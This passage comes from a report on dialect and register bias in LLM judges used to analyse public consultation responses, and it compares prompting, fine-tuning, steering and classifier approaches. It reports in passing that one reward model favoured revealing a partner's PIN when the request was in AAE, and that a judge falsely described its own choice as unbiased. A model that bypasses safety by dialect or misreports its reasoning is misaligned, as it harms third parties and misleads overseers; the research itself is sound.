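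The study measured only the penalty with the instruction, which was 1.90 points for Llama's essays. If informal essays would have lost 3.80 points without the instruction, it halved the penalty. If they would have lost 1.90 anyway, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 1.00, it increased the penalty by drawing attention to style. The published figures are consistent with all three.

The answers were also synthetic, and the researchers both wrote them and set the reference marks. Rewriting a formal argument in slang can make it less clear, so part of the penalty may have been for content. None of the alterations used a dialect such as AAE. Even so, two large models took more than a point off informal essays despite a direct instruction not to, so a public body that asks a model to score responses should not assume that the instruction has worked.

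### Polished English and hesitant English

The peer-review study's results are more favourable to newer models, at least on non-native wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each one in native-sounding, non-native-sounding, confident and hesitant English, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall score out of 10. The review prompt contained no instruction to ignore style.

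| Reviewer | Native version scored higher | Non-native version scored higher | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

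In the remaining cases both versions received the same score. None of the differences between native and non-native wording was statistically significant. Four of the six models rated the native versions as clearer, but this did not carry over into the overall score.

This does not show that the models are free of dialect bias, because the non-native versions were polished academic English. The rewriting prompt specified a narrower vocabulary and fewer stock academic phrases, and prohibited grammatical errors and unnatural word order. About two-thirds of the sentences were identical to those in the original paper. A reviewer that treats "is based on" and "rests on" alike may still penalise "ain't nobody asked us". The essays that lost marks in the grading study were much further from standard written English, so the two results do not conflict.

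Confidence had a larger effect. All six models preferred the confident version more often than the hesitant one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini to 7 times for Claude. These ratios leave out ties and overstate the effect, since the average gap was 0.1 to 0.8 points. But small gaps matter near a cut-off. Claude would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one.

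Follow-up tests on three of the models suggest that hesitant wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them. Adding hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing words like "clearly" made a significant difference only for Claude, and adding such words to the hesitant versions lowered scores further. In a consultation, this could disadvantage anyone who begins "I'm no expert, but". People write that way in every dialect, so a check that only compares dialect with standard English would miss this bias.

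### The same judge with and without a warning

Yin and colleagues ran the same judges with and without the instruction, whereas the grading study always included it and the peer-review study never did. Each test had 500 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and the judge had to pick the correct one. In one test, the correct answer sounded unsure and the wrong one sounded certain. In another, the correct answer was plain or casual, while the wrong one cited invented research in scholarly language. The instruction for this second test told the judge not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure or lacking citations, and added that a casual answer could still be right.

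| Judge | Hesitant correct answer, no warning | Hesitant correct answer, with warning | Plain or casual correct answer, no warning | Plain or casual correct answer, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The figures show how often the judge chose correctly. The warning roughly halved the mistakes that two of the judges made about hesitant answers, while Claude made hardly any even without it. It helped even more with nonsense written in a scholarly style, although Gemma still chose wrongly a quarter of the time. The prompts without a warning already told the judge to avoid bias and be objective, so the gains come from naming the specific problem.

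Asking the judge to check its decision afterwards is a common alternative, and it usually worked better than a warning across the seven biases in the study. It did worse on the scholarly answers. Claude first got 106 of these questions wrong, and the warning corrected 62 of them, while the check corrected only 28. Claude typically identified the citation as fake but classed its original choice as based on relevance and therefore unbiased. A judge's statement that dialect did not affect its decision is therefore weak evidence.

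These questions had a right answer, which makes bias easier to correct than in a judgement about which resident argued best. They also tested register, not dialect. The evidence for AAE is thinner and less encouraging. Kondapally and colleagues found that asking for fair ratings reduced bias in most cases, but the results varied from run to run. Wu and colleagues found prompting less effective than steering on every measure of bias they used.

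A stronger instruction can make an LLM judge disregard too much. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested five increasingly strict prompts against a preference for answers that display citations. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly less specific answer with citations over a better one without them 50.5% of the time, and stricter prompts cut this to zero.

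The researchers then used 100 pairs of answers in which both reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a supporting step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time under the plainest prompt. The second-strictest prompt told the judge to put correctness first, use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker and give no credit for presentation. Claude's rate fell to 71.5%, and it called the rest ties. The strictest prompt required a tie whenever the conclusions matched, and the rate fell to 11%. The 11% mostly shows that the model followed instructions, but the drop to 71.5% came under a prompt that explicitly allowed it to reward better support. The drop also varied between tasks and models. On a set of financial questions, Claude's rate was still 94% under the second-strictest prompt,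 but DeepSeek V4-Flash's fell to 46%.

In a consultation, the equivalent pair might be "The stop isn't safe" and "The stop isn't safe, the light's been out since March." Both responses take the same position, but the second identifies a fault the council can repair. A judge told to consider only the writer's position could treat them as equal. The prompt should therefore list what the judge should consider, such as reasons, examples, dates and frequency, as well as what it should ignore.

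Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost distinctions with a two-step method. The model first records each answer's claims and supporting reasons in fixed fields, leaving out the presentation, and then compares only these notes. This costs five to six times as much as a single judgement, and the note-taking step can determine part of the outcome. As with normalisation, anything the model misreads while taking notes never reaches the comparison.

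### Whether register is part of the content

An instruction to ignore register assumes that register adds nothing to what a person said. That assumption is usually safe for spelling, but less safe for anger and doubt. For example, "I might be wrong, but I think the new crossing could be risky for kids" and "The new crossing is dangerous for children" belong under the same theme, but a summary that attributes the second statement to both writers gives the first writer a certainty they chose not to express.

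The peer-review study has the same difficulty, because its hesitant versions may have weakened some claims. The researchers illustrated their method on their own paper, which describes changing the style of a text "while preserving its underlying research content". The hesitant version says "while seeking to preserve" it. This no longer claims that the content was preserved, so a reviewer who scores it lower has not necessarily shown bias. The hesitant versions also contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals and scored lowest on an automatic test of factual consistency. Some of the penalty was probably a reasonable response to weaker claims, but that would not justify judging the unchanged experiments more harshly.

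There is still a good argument for ignoring register. How forcefully people write depends on habit and schooling as well as how strongly they feel, and people can hedge out of politeness. A public body that gives more weight to confident responses will tend to favour people who are used to writing to officials. Models are also poor judges of tone across dialects. In the tests by Kondapally and colleagues, models rated AAE tweets as more aggressive than standard English versions of the same tweets. A count of "angry" responses based on such ratings would exaggerate the anger of AAE speakers.

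The case for keeping register is that officials need to know how people feel. Mild irritation about a bus route and fury after three ignored complaints may call for different replies, even if each counts as one response under "reliability". If register varies with the occasion, as Sharoff argues, it is also more likely than dialect to be part of the message.

Which argument wins depends on the task. Tone should not affect whether a response counts towards a theme, and it should not decide which responses are best argued. It does belong in a summary of how strongly people object or how sure they are. A prompt can ask for these separately, for instance:

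> Assign themes without regard to tone. Then record how certain the writer is and how strongly they feel, and copy the words that show it.

Copying the words lets an official see whether "strong anger" rests on "this is the third time I've written" or only on "ain't". The prompts that ask a rewriting model to preserve the writer's voice have a similar aim, but here the original wording remains available if the judge gets the tone wrong.

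### Meaning that the judge did not understand

An instruction can only help a judge use knowledge it already has. Yin and colleagues suggest that their warnings work because the model has the knowledge to judge fairly but does not apply it by default. That explanation fits cases where the model undervalues a response, but not cases where it misreads one. A judge that takes "They been cut the 42" to describe a recent cut will still do so after a reminder to be fair, and may put the wrong date in the summary even though it follows the instruction.

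This can affect the first step of an analysis as well as the details. Wu and colleagues asked six open models whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral, a task close to estimating whether a respondent agrees with a proposal. To limit the effect of translation errors, they looked at tweets that kept the same label after translation into standard English and back into AAE. Four of the models gave 13–21% of these tweets a different label in standard English. The other two did so for more than 40%, but they also often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet, so part of this was general inconsistency. The test cannot separate misreading from prejudice, but it shows that a simple label can depend on dialect even when nobody asks the model to judge the writer.

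Explaining the grammar in the prompt is a more promising remedy for misreading than asking for fairness. A public body could list a dozen constructions with their meanings, much as Zhou and colleagues did to produce AAE, and leave the responses unchanged. Like other instructions, this costs little, but like rule-based rewriting, it cannot cover unfamiliar idioms or determine which meaning of "been" a writer intended. The judge could flag such sentences as ambiguous and leave the decision to someone who knows the dialect.

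## Training or steering the judge with matched pairs

A judge trained on thousands of dialect responses can learn idioms missing from any list of constructions in a prompt, and it still reads each response as the resident wrote it.

Training on matched pairs risks fixing in advance which differences matter. If the training data treat "The 14 be late" and "The 14 is late" as equivalent, the judge learns to ignore the habitual meaning of "be", and will keep ignoring it in every later consultation.

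### Where a ready-made judge can pick up the bias

Developers usually finish a chat model by training it to give answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of people's choices and use it to score the other answers. If the reward model scores AAE less accurately than standard English, the chat model can learn its mistakes.

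In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to convert the prompts and both answers into AAE, changing the grammar and some of the spelling. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Because both answers were in AAE, a simple preference for standard English cannot explain the fall.

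Some of the mistakes were serious. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored the answer that revealed the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues found little AAE in reward models' training data and think this may be part of the cause. If so, adding dialect examples is a sensible remedy.

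These were fairly small open models scoring chatbot answers, so the four points do not predict how a current judge would handle comments about a bus route. But they suggest that a public body cannot assume a supplier's training has dealt with dialect.

### How the training works

Counterfactual augmentation adds matched pairs to the training data so that the judge learns to give both versions the same result. The "counterfactual" is what the judge would have decided if the same person had written in another dialect. Garg and colleagues (2019), whose approach Kondapally and colleagues adapted, made pairs by swapping identity words, such as "gay" and "straight". Dialect pairs take more work because the whole sentence may change.

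For a consultation, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Collect responses in the dialect and ask people who speak it to write each one in standard English. A second speaker checks that both versions say the same thing, including how often something happens and how sure the writer is.
2. Choose the target, which is the label or score that the judge should give to both versions.
3. Set some pairs aside for testing, keeping the two halves of each pair together. Use the rest to adjust the judge's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until its results for both versions are close to the target.
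4. Run the judge on the unseen pairs. Measure how far its two results still differ and, separately, how often they are correct.

In the third step, the training program tries to make this total as small as possible:

total error = error on the standard version + error on the dialect version

Both errors use the same target, so the total reaches zero only when the judge gives the two versions the same correct result.

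The usual measure for the fourth step is the counterfactual gap, the average size of the difference between the two scores. For N pairs, it is:

gap = (1/N) × Σ |standard score − dialect score|

The vertical bars make each difference count as positive, whichever version scored higher. Suppose a judge scores each version in three invented pairs from 1 to 5 for how serious a problem it describes.

| Dialect version | Standard English version | Dialect score | Standard score | Size of difference |
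|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ain't nobody asked us. | Nobody asked us. | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| It's no shelter at the stop. | There is no shelter at the stop. | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| They been cut the 42. | They cut the 42 a long time ago. | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The differences add up to 3, so the gap is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 point. If the analyst kept the plus and minus signs, the average would be (2 + 0 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33 points in favour of standard English. A team needs both figures because the first measures how much dialect changes individual results and the second shows which group loses overall. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, the gap is the share of pairs whose label changes.

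A small gap does not prove that a judge is good, since one that gave every response a 3 would have a gap of zero and be useless. A large gap can also come from inconsistency, because a model whose scores vary from run to run can give the same text different scores. Scoring the dialect version twice shows how much of the gap comes from this noise.

### Fine-tuning on 2,019 pairs of tweets

The rating experiment by Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 tweets that an earlier project had identified as AAE with 99.9% confidence, along with standard English versions by crowd workers. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 each rated every tweet five times on twelve traits, which formed six pairs of opposites, such as politeness and rudeness. The researchers used the most common of the five scores.

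When the models rated tweets one at a time, Llama had the largest gaps, including 0.27 for incoherence and 0.23 for rudeness. Most of the other two models' gaps were between 0.08 and 0.17. The researchers describe these figures as normalised, but their formula does not show how. If they divided by four, the difference between the lowest and highest scores, a gap of 0.27 would be about one point on the scale.

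Part of Llama's gap is probably noise. Llama's consistency score across the five runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the trait and dialect, while DeepSeek's ranged from 0.37 to 0.71. All three models were less consistent on AAE than on standard English. In a consultation, a dialect writer's result would therefore depend more on chance than a standard English writer's, even if the averages for the two groups were equal.

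The next table gives the average scores when the models saw both versions side by side, with the standard English score first.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Small GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
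| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

DeepSeek's scores for the AAE and standard versions differed most on traits that describe how somebody writes and hardly at all on determination. One AAE tweet in the study begins "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready". In the side-by-side test, DeepSeek gave both versions of this tweet 3 for intelligence, but it gave the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the standard version 2. This matters for any method that shows a judge two versions at once.

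Naming the dialect widened the gaps for DeepSeek and the small GPT-4 when they compared tweets side by side, but slightly reduced bias for DeepSeek and Llama when they rated each tweet on its own. The paper's discussion says the label made bias worse for every model and trait, which is a stronger claim than its detailed results support.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They used 1,376 pairs for training and 173 for testing. For both versions of a tweet, the target was the score Llama had given the standard version when rating it alone. The final training run took an hour, after 34 experiments to find good settings.

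When Llama rated tweets one at a time, fine-tuning reduced the average difference for about half the traits and increased it for others. The caption to the results figure reports improvement on many of the positive traits, and the introduction lists intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation. The main text says almost the opposite: laziness, unsophistication and incoherence improved, while intelligence and articulation got worse. A confusion over signs may explain the discrepancy. An advantage for standard English is a positive number on intelligence but a negative one on stupidity, so the same upward bar on a chart means a wider gap for one trait and a narrower gap for the other.

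The paper is more consistent in reporting that the gains did not reliably carry over to the side-by-side test. This is unsurprising, because every training example was a tweet rated on its own. A public body should test a judge in the same format it plans to use, and a judge trained on single responses should probably keep assessing them one at a time.

The researchers' prompt for fair ratings, which was less consistent from run to run, included the line "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation." According to their main text, it sometimes reduced bias more than fine-tuning did, particularly in the side-by-side test, but the figure captions describe the changes as small and mixed. Neither method gave a reliable improvement across all twelve traits.

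Refusals make it harder to compare results from before and after training. Before training, Llama declined to answer 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the standard ones in the one-at-a-time test, often because it treated them as requests to profile a person. After training, it declined 5.46% and 2.85%. The researchers left refusals out of their analysis, so the two sets of results may cover different tweets. Fewer refusals would itself help a consultation, because responses that the judge refuses to assess go uncounted.

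The study could measure whether two ratings were equal but not whether they were right, since a tweet has no correct score for intelligence. Theme mapping has answers that people can check, so it may be an easier task to train for, though this experiment cannot confirm that.

### Which version sets the target

Using the model's standard English score as the target means nobody has to label anything. Kondapally and colleagues chose it because the standard versions received fewer negative ratings, and they say they did not intend to make standard English the norm. They acknowledge that the choice still makes one dialect the reference point for the other, and that the training may equalise scores without removing the prejudice behind them.

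Training the judge toward the standard score is reasonable for ratings such as "lazy", because that score is at least free of the dialect penalty, and moving both scores to the AAE level would spread the penalty to everyone. It is less suitable for content. If the judge misses the complaint in the standard version of a response, training will teach it to miss the complaint in the dialect version too. The gap will fall to zero while the judge becomes less accurate.

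The target also carries over any mistake in the standard version. Suppose a resident wrote "They been cut the 42" and a crowd worker turned it into "They have cut the 42". If the judge correctly labels the second sentence as describing a recent cut, "recent" becomes the target for the first. Normalisation would make that mistake in one response, but a judge trained on the pair could repeat it wherever the construction appears.

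A better target for a consultation is a label from a person who knows the dialect and has read the original. The judge's labels for both versions then have to match what the resident meant. This costs more. Human readers can also be prejudiced, so at least two people should label each response independently. For subjective ratings, the judge's own standard English score is a reasonable fallback, although a public body might do better to stop asking for such ratings.

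### Steering the judge while it runs

Steering changes a model's internal calculations as it reads a text, without changing its weights. Wu and colleagues applied it to six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They started with 17,495 AAE tweets of at least ten words. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. Removing 16 failed translations left 17,479 sets of three texts.

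The back-translations are the researchers' control for translation errors in their sentiment test. If the translator weakened a complaint, it will probably still be weaker after translation back into AAE, and the judge will probably change its label for that version too. Leaving out such tweets gives this measure:

agreement = P(AAE label = standard label, given that AAE label = back-translated label)

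They also restricted the measure to back-translations that native speakers had judged natural. This raised agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09 over a simple count of matching labels, and 82% to 95% of the disagreement remained. Changes introduced by the translator therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

The control can still miss some errors. A translator might turn "The 14 be late" into "The 14 is late" and then restore the "be" when translating back. The two AAE versions would match even though the standard English version had lost the meaning that the bus is habitually late. Three native speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the sets, and all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases. That figure measures their agreement, not the share of translations that were accurate.

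#### How the method changes a model

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Wu and colleagues ran 7,000 matched pairs through each model, subtracted the standard English activations from the AAE ones and averaged the differences. This average is called a direction, and it is a pattern of increases and decreases in the activations that usually accompanies AAE.

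In a toy model with only two activations, AAE texts might average (3, 1) and their standard versions (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. Only the first activation varies with dialect.

The researchers next looked for the layers with the most influence. They took 1,200 AAE sentences, added random noise to the model's representation of the words that marked the dialect, and restored the clean activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to move the model towards continuing the sentence in AAE. While the model runs, the method changes the activations in those layers at every word or part of a word:

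new activations = old activations + strength × layer weight × direction

With a strength of 0.6 and a layer weight of 0.5, the toy model's first number would rise by 0.3 and its second would stay the same. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 further pairs to choose the strength for each model and tested the result on another 2,000.

#### Results against prompting and fine-tuning

The table shows the share of test pairs in which both versions received the same sentiment label, before the adjustment for translation errors. One prompt included an instruction to treat the dialects as equivalent, and the other included four worked examples.

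| Model | Unchanged | Prompt with instruction | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Phi-3 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

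Steering worked best on every model. For Phi-4, it cut the share of pairs with different labels from 26% to 14%. If a consultation with 500 dialect responses showed the same pattern, the number whose label depended on dialect would fall from 130 to 70. Agreement on the stricter measure rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

Steering had a smaller advantage for Phi-3 and Mistral, where it beat the next best method by 0.02, which is no more than the margin of error on each figure. Giving the model four examples, which a public body can do with any commercial system, worked better than fine-tuning for four of the six models.

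The fine-tuning in this study also differed from counterfactual augmentation. Wu and colleagues trained the models to continue a text in its own dialect, whereas a consultation judge would learn to give both versions in a matched pair the same label. The comparison therefore cannot show whether steering is better than training a judge directly to treat both versions equally.

Steering was designed for the same purpose and worked well. Native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts. They found the steered one matched the writer's dialect better in 73.0% of judgements and preferred the unsteered one in 9.8%. It is less obvious why steering also makes labels agree, since it adds the same numbers to both versions of a text. The labels might match more often without being more accurate, and the test had no human sentiment labels to check them against.

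Too much steering harms a model's handling of standard English. In the tests used to set the strength, raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 increased Phi-4's agreement only from 0.85 to 0.87, while the share of standard English texts it continued in standard English fell from 88% to 68%. A team that looked only at agreement would have picked 1.0, the more damaging setting. At the strengths the researchers chose, scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by no more than 2.5 points.

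### A judge trained on local speech

Training on matched pairs teaches a judge to treat two versions of a text alike. The judge may also need to learn what the dialect means, and a public body can teach it this by training it on labelled local writing, without any pairs. Singapore's government already uses a system of this kind called LionGuard, which its technology agency GovTech built to detect hateful, sexual and other unsafe text in Singlish. Singlish is the everyday English of Singapore, which mixes in words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and other languages.

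Foo and Khoo (2024) built the first version of *LionGuard* from 138,000 online forum comments labelled by three LLMs. They trained the basic safe-or-unsafe classifier only on comments where all three models agreed. It outperformed widely used moderation tools by 14% on Singlish text, and classifiers that identified the type of harm outperformed them by up to 51%.

The second version needs much less data. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an OpenAI embedding model turns each comment into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier is used to predict from them whether the comment is unsafe. GovTech trains only the classifier, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. The training set has 26,207 texts, most of them local forum comments.

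LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1% on a public Singlish test, compared with 69.6% for the best competing product. The classifier averaged 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets. Adding the English datasets to the Singaporean comments raised the average by only 1.2 percentage points, to 81.5%.

A larger model's results did not clearly justify its longer training time. In an early trial, Tan and colleagues spent 16 hours fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter moderation model on a specialised graphics processor. It scored 82.1% on their own test and 89.8% on the public Singlish test. The small classifier scored 82.9% and 85.8% after a minute of training.

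LionGuard detects abuse, which has recognisable vocabulary, so sorting opinions about a bypass could be harder than its task. Its labels also come mainly from LLMs. GovTech chose the three models that agreed best with six human annotators, but if all three misread the same phrase, the mistake enters the training data. Keeping only the comments the models agree on also removes many of the difficult ones, where dialect may cause the most trouble.

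The design works best for a judgement that stays the same across consultations, such as whether a respondent supports a proposal. Themes change with each consultation, so a theme classifier would need new labelled examples every time.

### Synthetic pairs and real ones

Real dialect writing is scarce, but standard English converted into dialect by rule can be a misleading substitute. Earlier work found that rule-made AAE can understate how much accuracy a model loses. Experiments by Mire and colleagues suggest that it can also exaggerate a model's bias against the dialect. They compared the scores that 17 reward models gave to standard English and AAE versions of the same text. All 17 preferred standard English when the AAE was rule-made. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE, and two showed no significant preference.

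One explanation is that the models gave lower scores to unnatural text. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. However, the contrast with the human-written pairs is hard to interpret, because those pairs were mostly tweets with no prompt, and reward models don't normally score that kind of text.

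Machine-generated examples can make a trained judge worse. When GovTech translated its Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil and added them to the training data, the F1 score on one Tamil test fell from 50.9% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translating model weakened offensive comments or missed their context, so the labels no longer matched the text. Translating between dialects changes a text less than translating between languages, but it can make labels wrong for the same reason.

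GovTech kept about 2,000 real local comments that a model had reworded as questions to a chatbot. A model then checked the reworded versions. Synthetic text is also useful for testing one construction at a time, for example by changing only "there's no shelter" to "it's no shelter" in otherwise identical responses. But it is a poor substitute for real dialect in the main training set, because the judge may learn only the constructions that the generation rules produce.

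Wu and colleagues translated AAE written by real people into standard English, so any translation mistakes are in the standard half of each pair. A human label on the original AAE is therefore especially valuable, because a target taken from the standard half would carry over any mistakes in the translation.

Even real AAE tweets are only a partial match for consultation responses, which are often longer and address an official body. The best source of pairs is probably the public body's past consultations, with standard versions written by speakers of the dialect. Neither Kondapally's training nor Wu's steering was tested on a dialect other than AAE, so a judge improved for AAE speakers may do no better for speakers of other dialects. The body should therefore also collect examples of each dialect it expects to receive.

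### Access to the model

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and the fine-tuning in both AAE studies required access to the model's weights. A public body can get both by running an open model on its own or rented computers. A commercial supplier may offer some fine-tuning as a service, but it will rarely let a customer change activations while the model runs. A steering direction found for one model will not work in another, because their layers represent text with different numbers, so the public body would have to repeat the work each time it replaced the model.

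LionGuard's design avoids most of this problem because the large model stays with the supplier, while the public body owns the classifier that makes the decision. GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page offers one version that uses OpenAI's embeddings, another that uses Google's, and a "lite" version with an embedding model that agencies can run themselves. The classifier still depends on the embeddings it receives, and Tan and colleagues warn that an update to the embedding model may mean retraining and retesting the classifier.

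A body that can't change any of these things can still use matched pairs to test the judge. It can send both versions of each response in separate requests and compare the results. If the results differ no more than they do between two runs on the same text, and the labels are accurate for both versions, training the judge would bring little benefit.

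## Keeping the original text alongside the rewrite

A public body that cannot retrain or steer its judge can still choose which text the judge reads, and it can keep the resident's own words when it rewrites them. If "They been cut the 42" stays in the system, somebody can notice that the rewrite has turned an old cut into a recent one.

Keeping the original can mean four different designs:

- The judge reads only the rewrite, and the original stays on file for officials to consult.
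- The judge reads both versions in one prompt and gives a single result.
- The judge assesses each version in a separate request, and a person reads every response where the two results differ.
- The judge assesses the rewrite, and a second step checks its result against the original.

### Originals on file

UK public bodies have a legal reason to keep the original responses accessible. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements for a fair consultation, known as the Gunning requirements after a 1985 case. The fourth is that "the product of consultation must be conscientiously taken into account" when the body finalises its proposals. Lord Wilson linked fairness to three purposes of consultation: giving decision-makers all the relevant information, sparing people a sense of injustice, and reflecting the democratic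 principle. A rewrite that loses a fact works against the first purpose, and residents who learn that officials considered altered words may well feel a sense of injustice.

The judgment does not settle how software may process responses. Haringey lost because its consultation document implied that cutting council tax support was the only way to meet a funding shortfall, and nobody accused it of misreading the replies. The requirements also do not cover every government request for views. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that they did not apply to a government survey.

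Even so, an inaccurate analysis carries some legal risk. *AI in consultation analysis*, published by the Consultation Institute, which sells training in the field, argues that decision-makers have not given responses conscientious consideration if an AI summary omitted or misdescribed them. In a case about council day centres, published by the National Archives, claimants similarly argued that officers had presented the responses inaccurately to decision-makers. DSIT's May 2025 record for Consult also mentions unresolved legal concerns about using AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

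According to DSIT, the Consult team formats the data but leaves the free-text responses unchanged, and officials can edit any result they disagree with. A body that adds a rewriting step could keep the same safeguard by linking every theme assignment to the original response. Consult's judge already gives a reason for each theme it assigns, and a prompt could require that reason to quote the resident's own words.

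Storing the original text changes nothing until somebody reads it. The Consultation Institute points to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, and warns that officials scrutinise a document less when it looks authoritative. "They have cut the 42" reads like a normal sentence, so an official has no reason to check the original. An official who does check may still miss the error, as the court reporters' mistakes suggest. Stored originals are therefore most useful if someone who knows the dialect reads a random sample of them, preferably before seeing the judge's results.

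Decision-makers can also be given quotations in the original wording, so that at least some of what they read has not been rewritten. Haringey's councillors received an analysis with numerous quotations from residents, many in vivid language, and the officers' report recommended sparing disabled people from the cut partly because of the responses.

### Both versions in one prompt

A judge that reads both versions can use the rewrite to understand unfamiliar grammar and the original to recover what the rewrite lost. The prompt needs to state which version counts, for example:

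> Below is one response in two forms: the resident's own words and a reading aid. Assign themes to the resident's own words. Use the aid where the grammar is unfamiliar. If the two differ in meaning, follow the resident's own words and report the difference.

The rewrite would keep the judge from reading the two negatives in "Ain't nobody asked us" as a positive. If a poor rewrite dropped the stressed "been" from "They been cut the 42", the judge could still find it in the original. Lin and colleagues used a similar arrangement when they tested rephrasing, which generally raised scores.

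The judge might rely on whichever version it finds easier. Wu and colleagues found that models prefer standard English when they continue a text. If this preference also affects how a judge reads, including the original in the prompt might not change the result. A team can check this by planting errors in the rewrites, such as pairing "They been cut the 42" with the incorrect "They cut the 42 last week", and counting how often the judge follows the original.

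Kondapally and colleagues found that bias usually grew when models saw an AAE tweet beside its standard English version. This is a more serious objection, and on its face it is a reason never to put both versions in the same prompt.

Kondapally and colleagues had a model rate two tweets for traits such as intelligence, which in effect meant comparing two writers. They expected bias to grow because a direct contrast makes small differences stand out, and they compared the set-up to drawing up a hiring shortlist. By contrast, a consultation judge reads two versions of one person's response and produces one list of themes, so it has no second writer to prefer and no scale on which to rank the two versions.

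This is a good reason to doubt that the result carries over, but it does not show that the design is safe. The standard version could still draw the judge's attention to the dialect, which could affect its answer to any question about how clear or well argued the response is. Until somebody tests the design, a cautious team would use the joint prompt for assigning themes but not for rating quality. It would also call the second text a "reading aid" and avoid naming the dialect, because naming it can increase bias.

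#### A test that would decide it

The experiment needs real dialect responses, with themes labelled by people who speak the dialect. The same judge would analyse every response under four conditions.

| Text in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original only | Shows how well the judge reads the dialect |
| Rewrite only | Shows the effect of normalisation |
| Original and standard English rewrite | Tests the joint prompt |
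| Original and a paraphrase in the same dialect | Shows the effect of having any two versions |

The last condition matters because a second version makes the prompt longer and repeats the point, which could change the result whatever the dialect. If the judge does worse with a standard English rewrite than with a dialect paraphrase, the contrast between dialects is probably the cause. The judge should also rate how well argued each response is, because the harm might appear in the ratings but not in the themes.

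Each response goes through every condition, so the comparison depends on the responses where only one condition gives the right answer. Suppose the judge gets *b* responses right only with both versions and *c* right only with the rewrite. A standard statistic for this, known as McNemar's test, is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than one time in 20 if the two conditions were equally good. If b is 40 and c is 22, the result is 18² ÷ 62, or about 5.2, which favours showing both versions. If b is 34 and c is 28, it is about 0.6, and the team has no good evidence of a difference.

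Wu and colleagues' corpus contains most of the text needed for a first attempt, and its back-translations could serve as the dialect paraphrases. But the tweets have no consultation themes, and an earlier project used demographic data to infer which of them came from AAE speakers. Responses to a public body's own past consultations would give a more relevant answer.

### Judging each version separately

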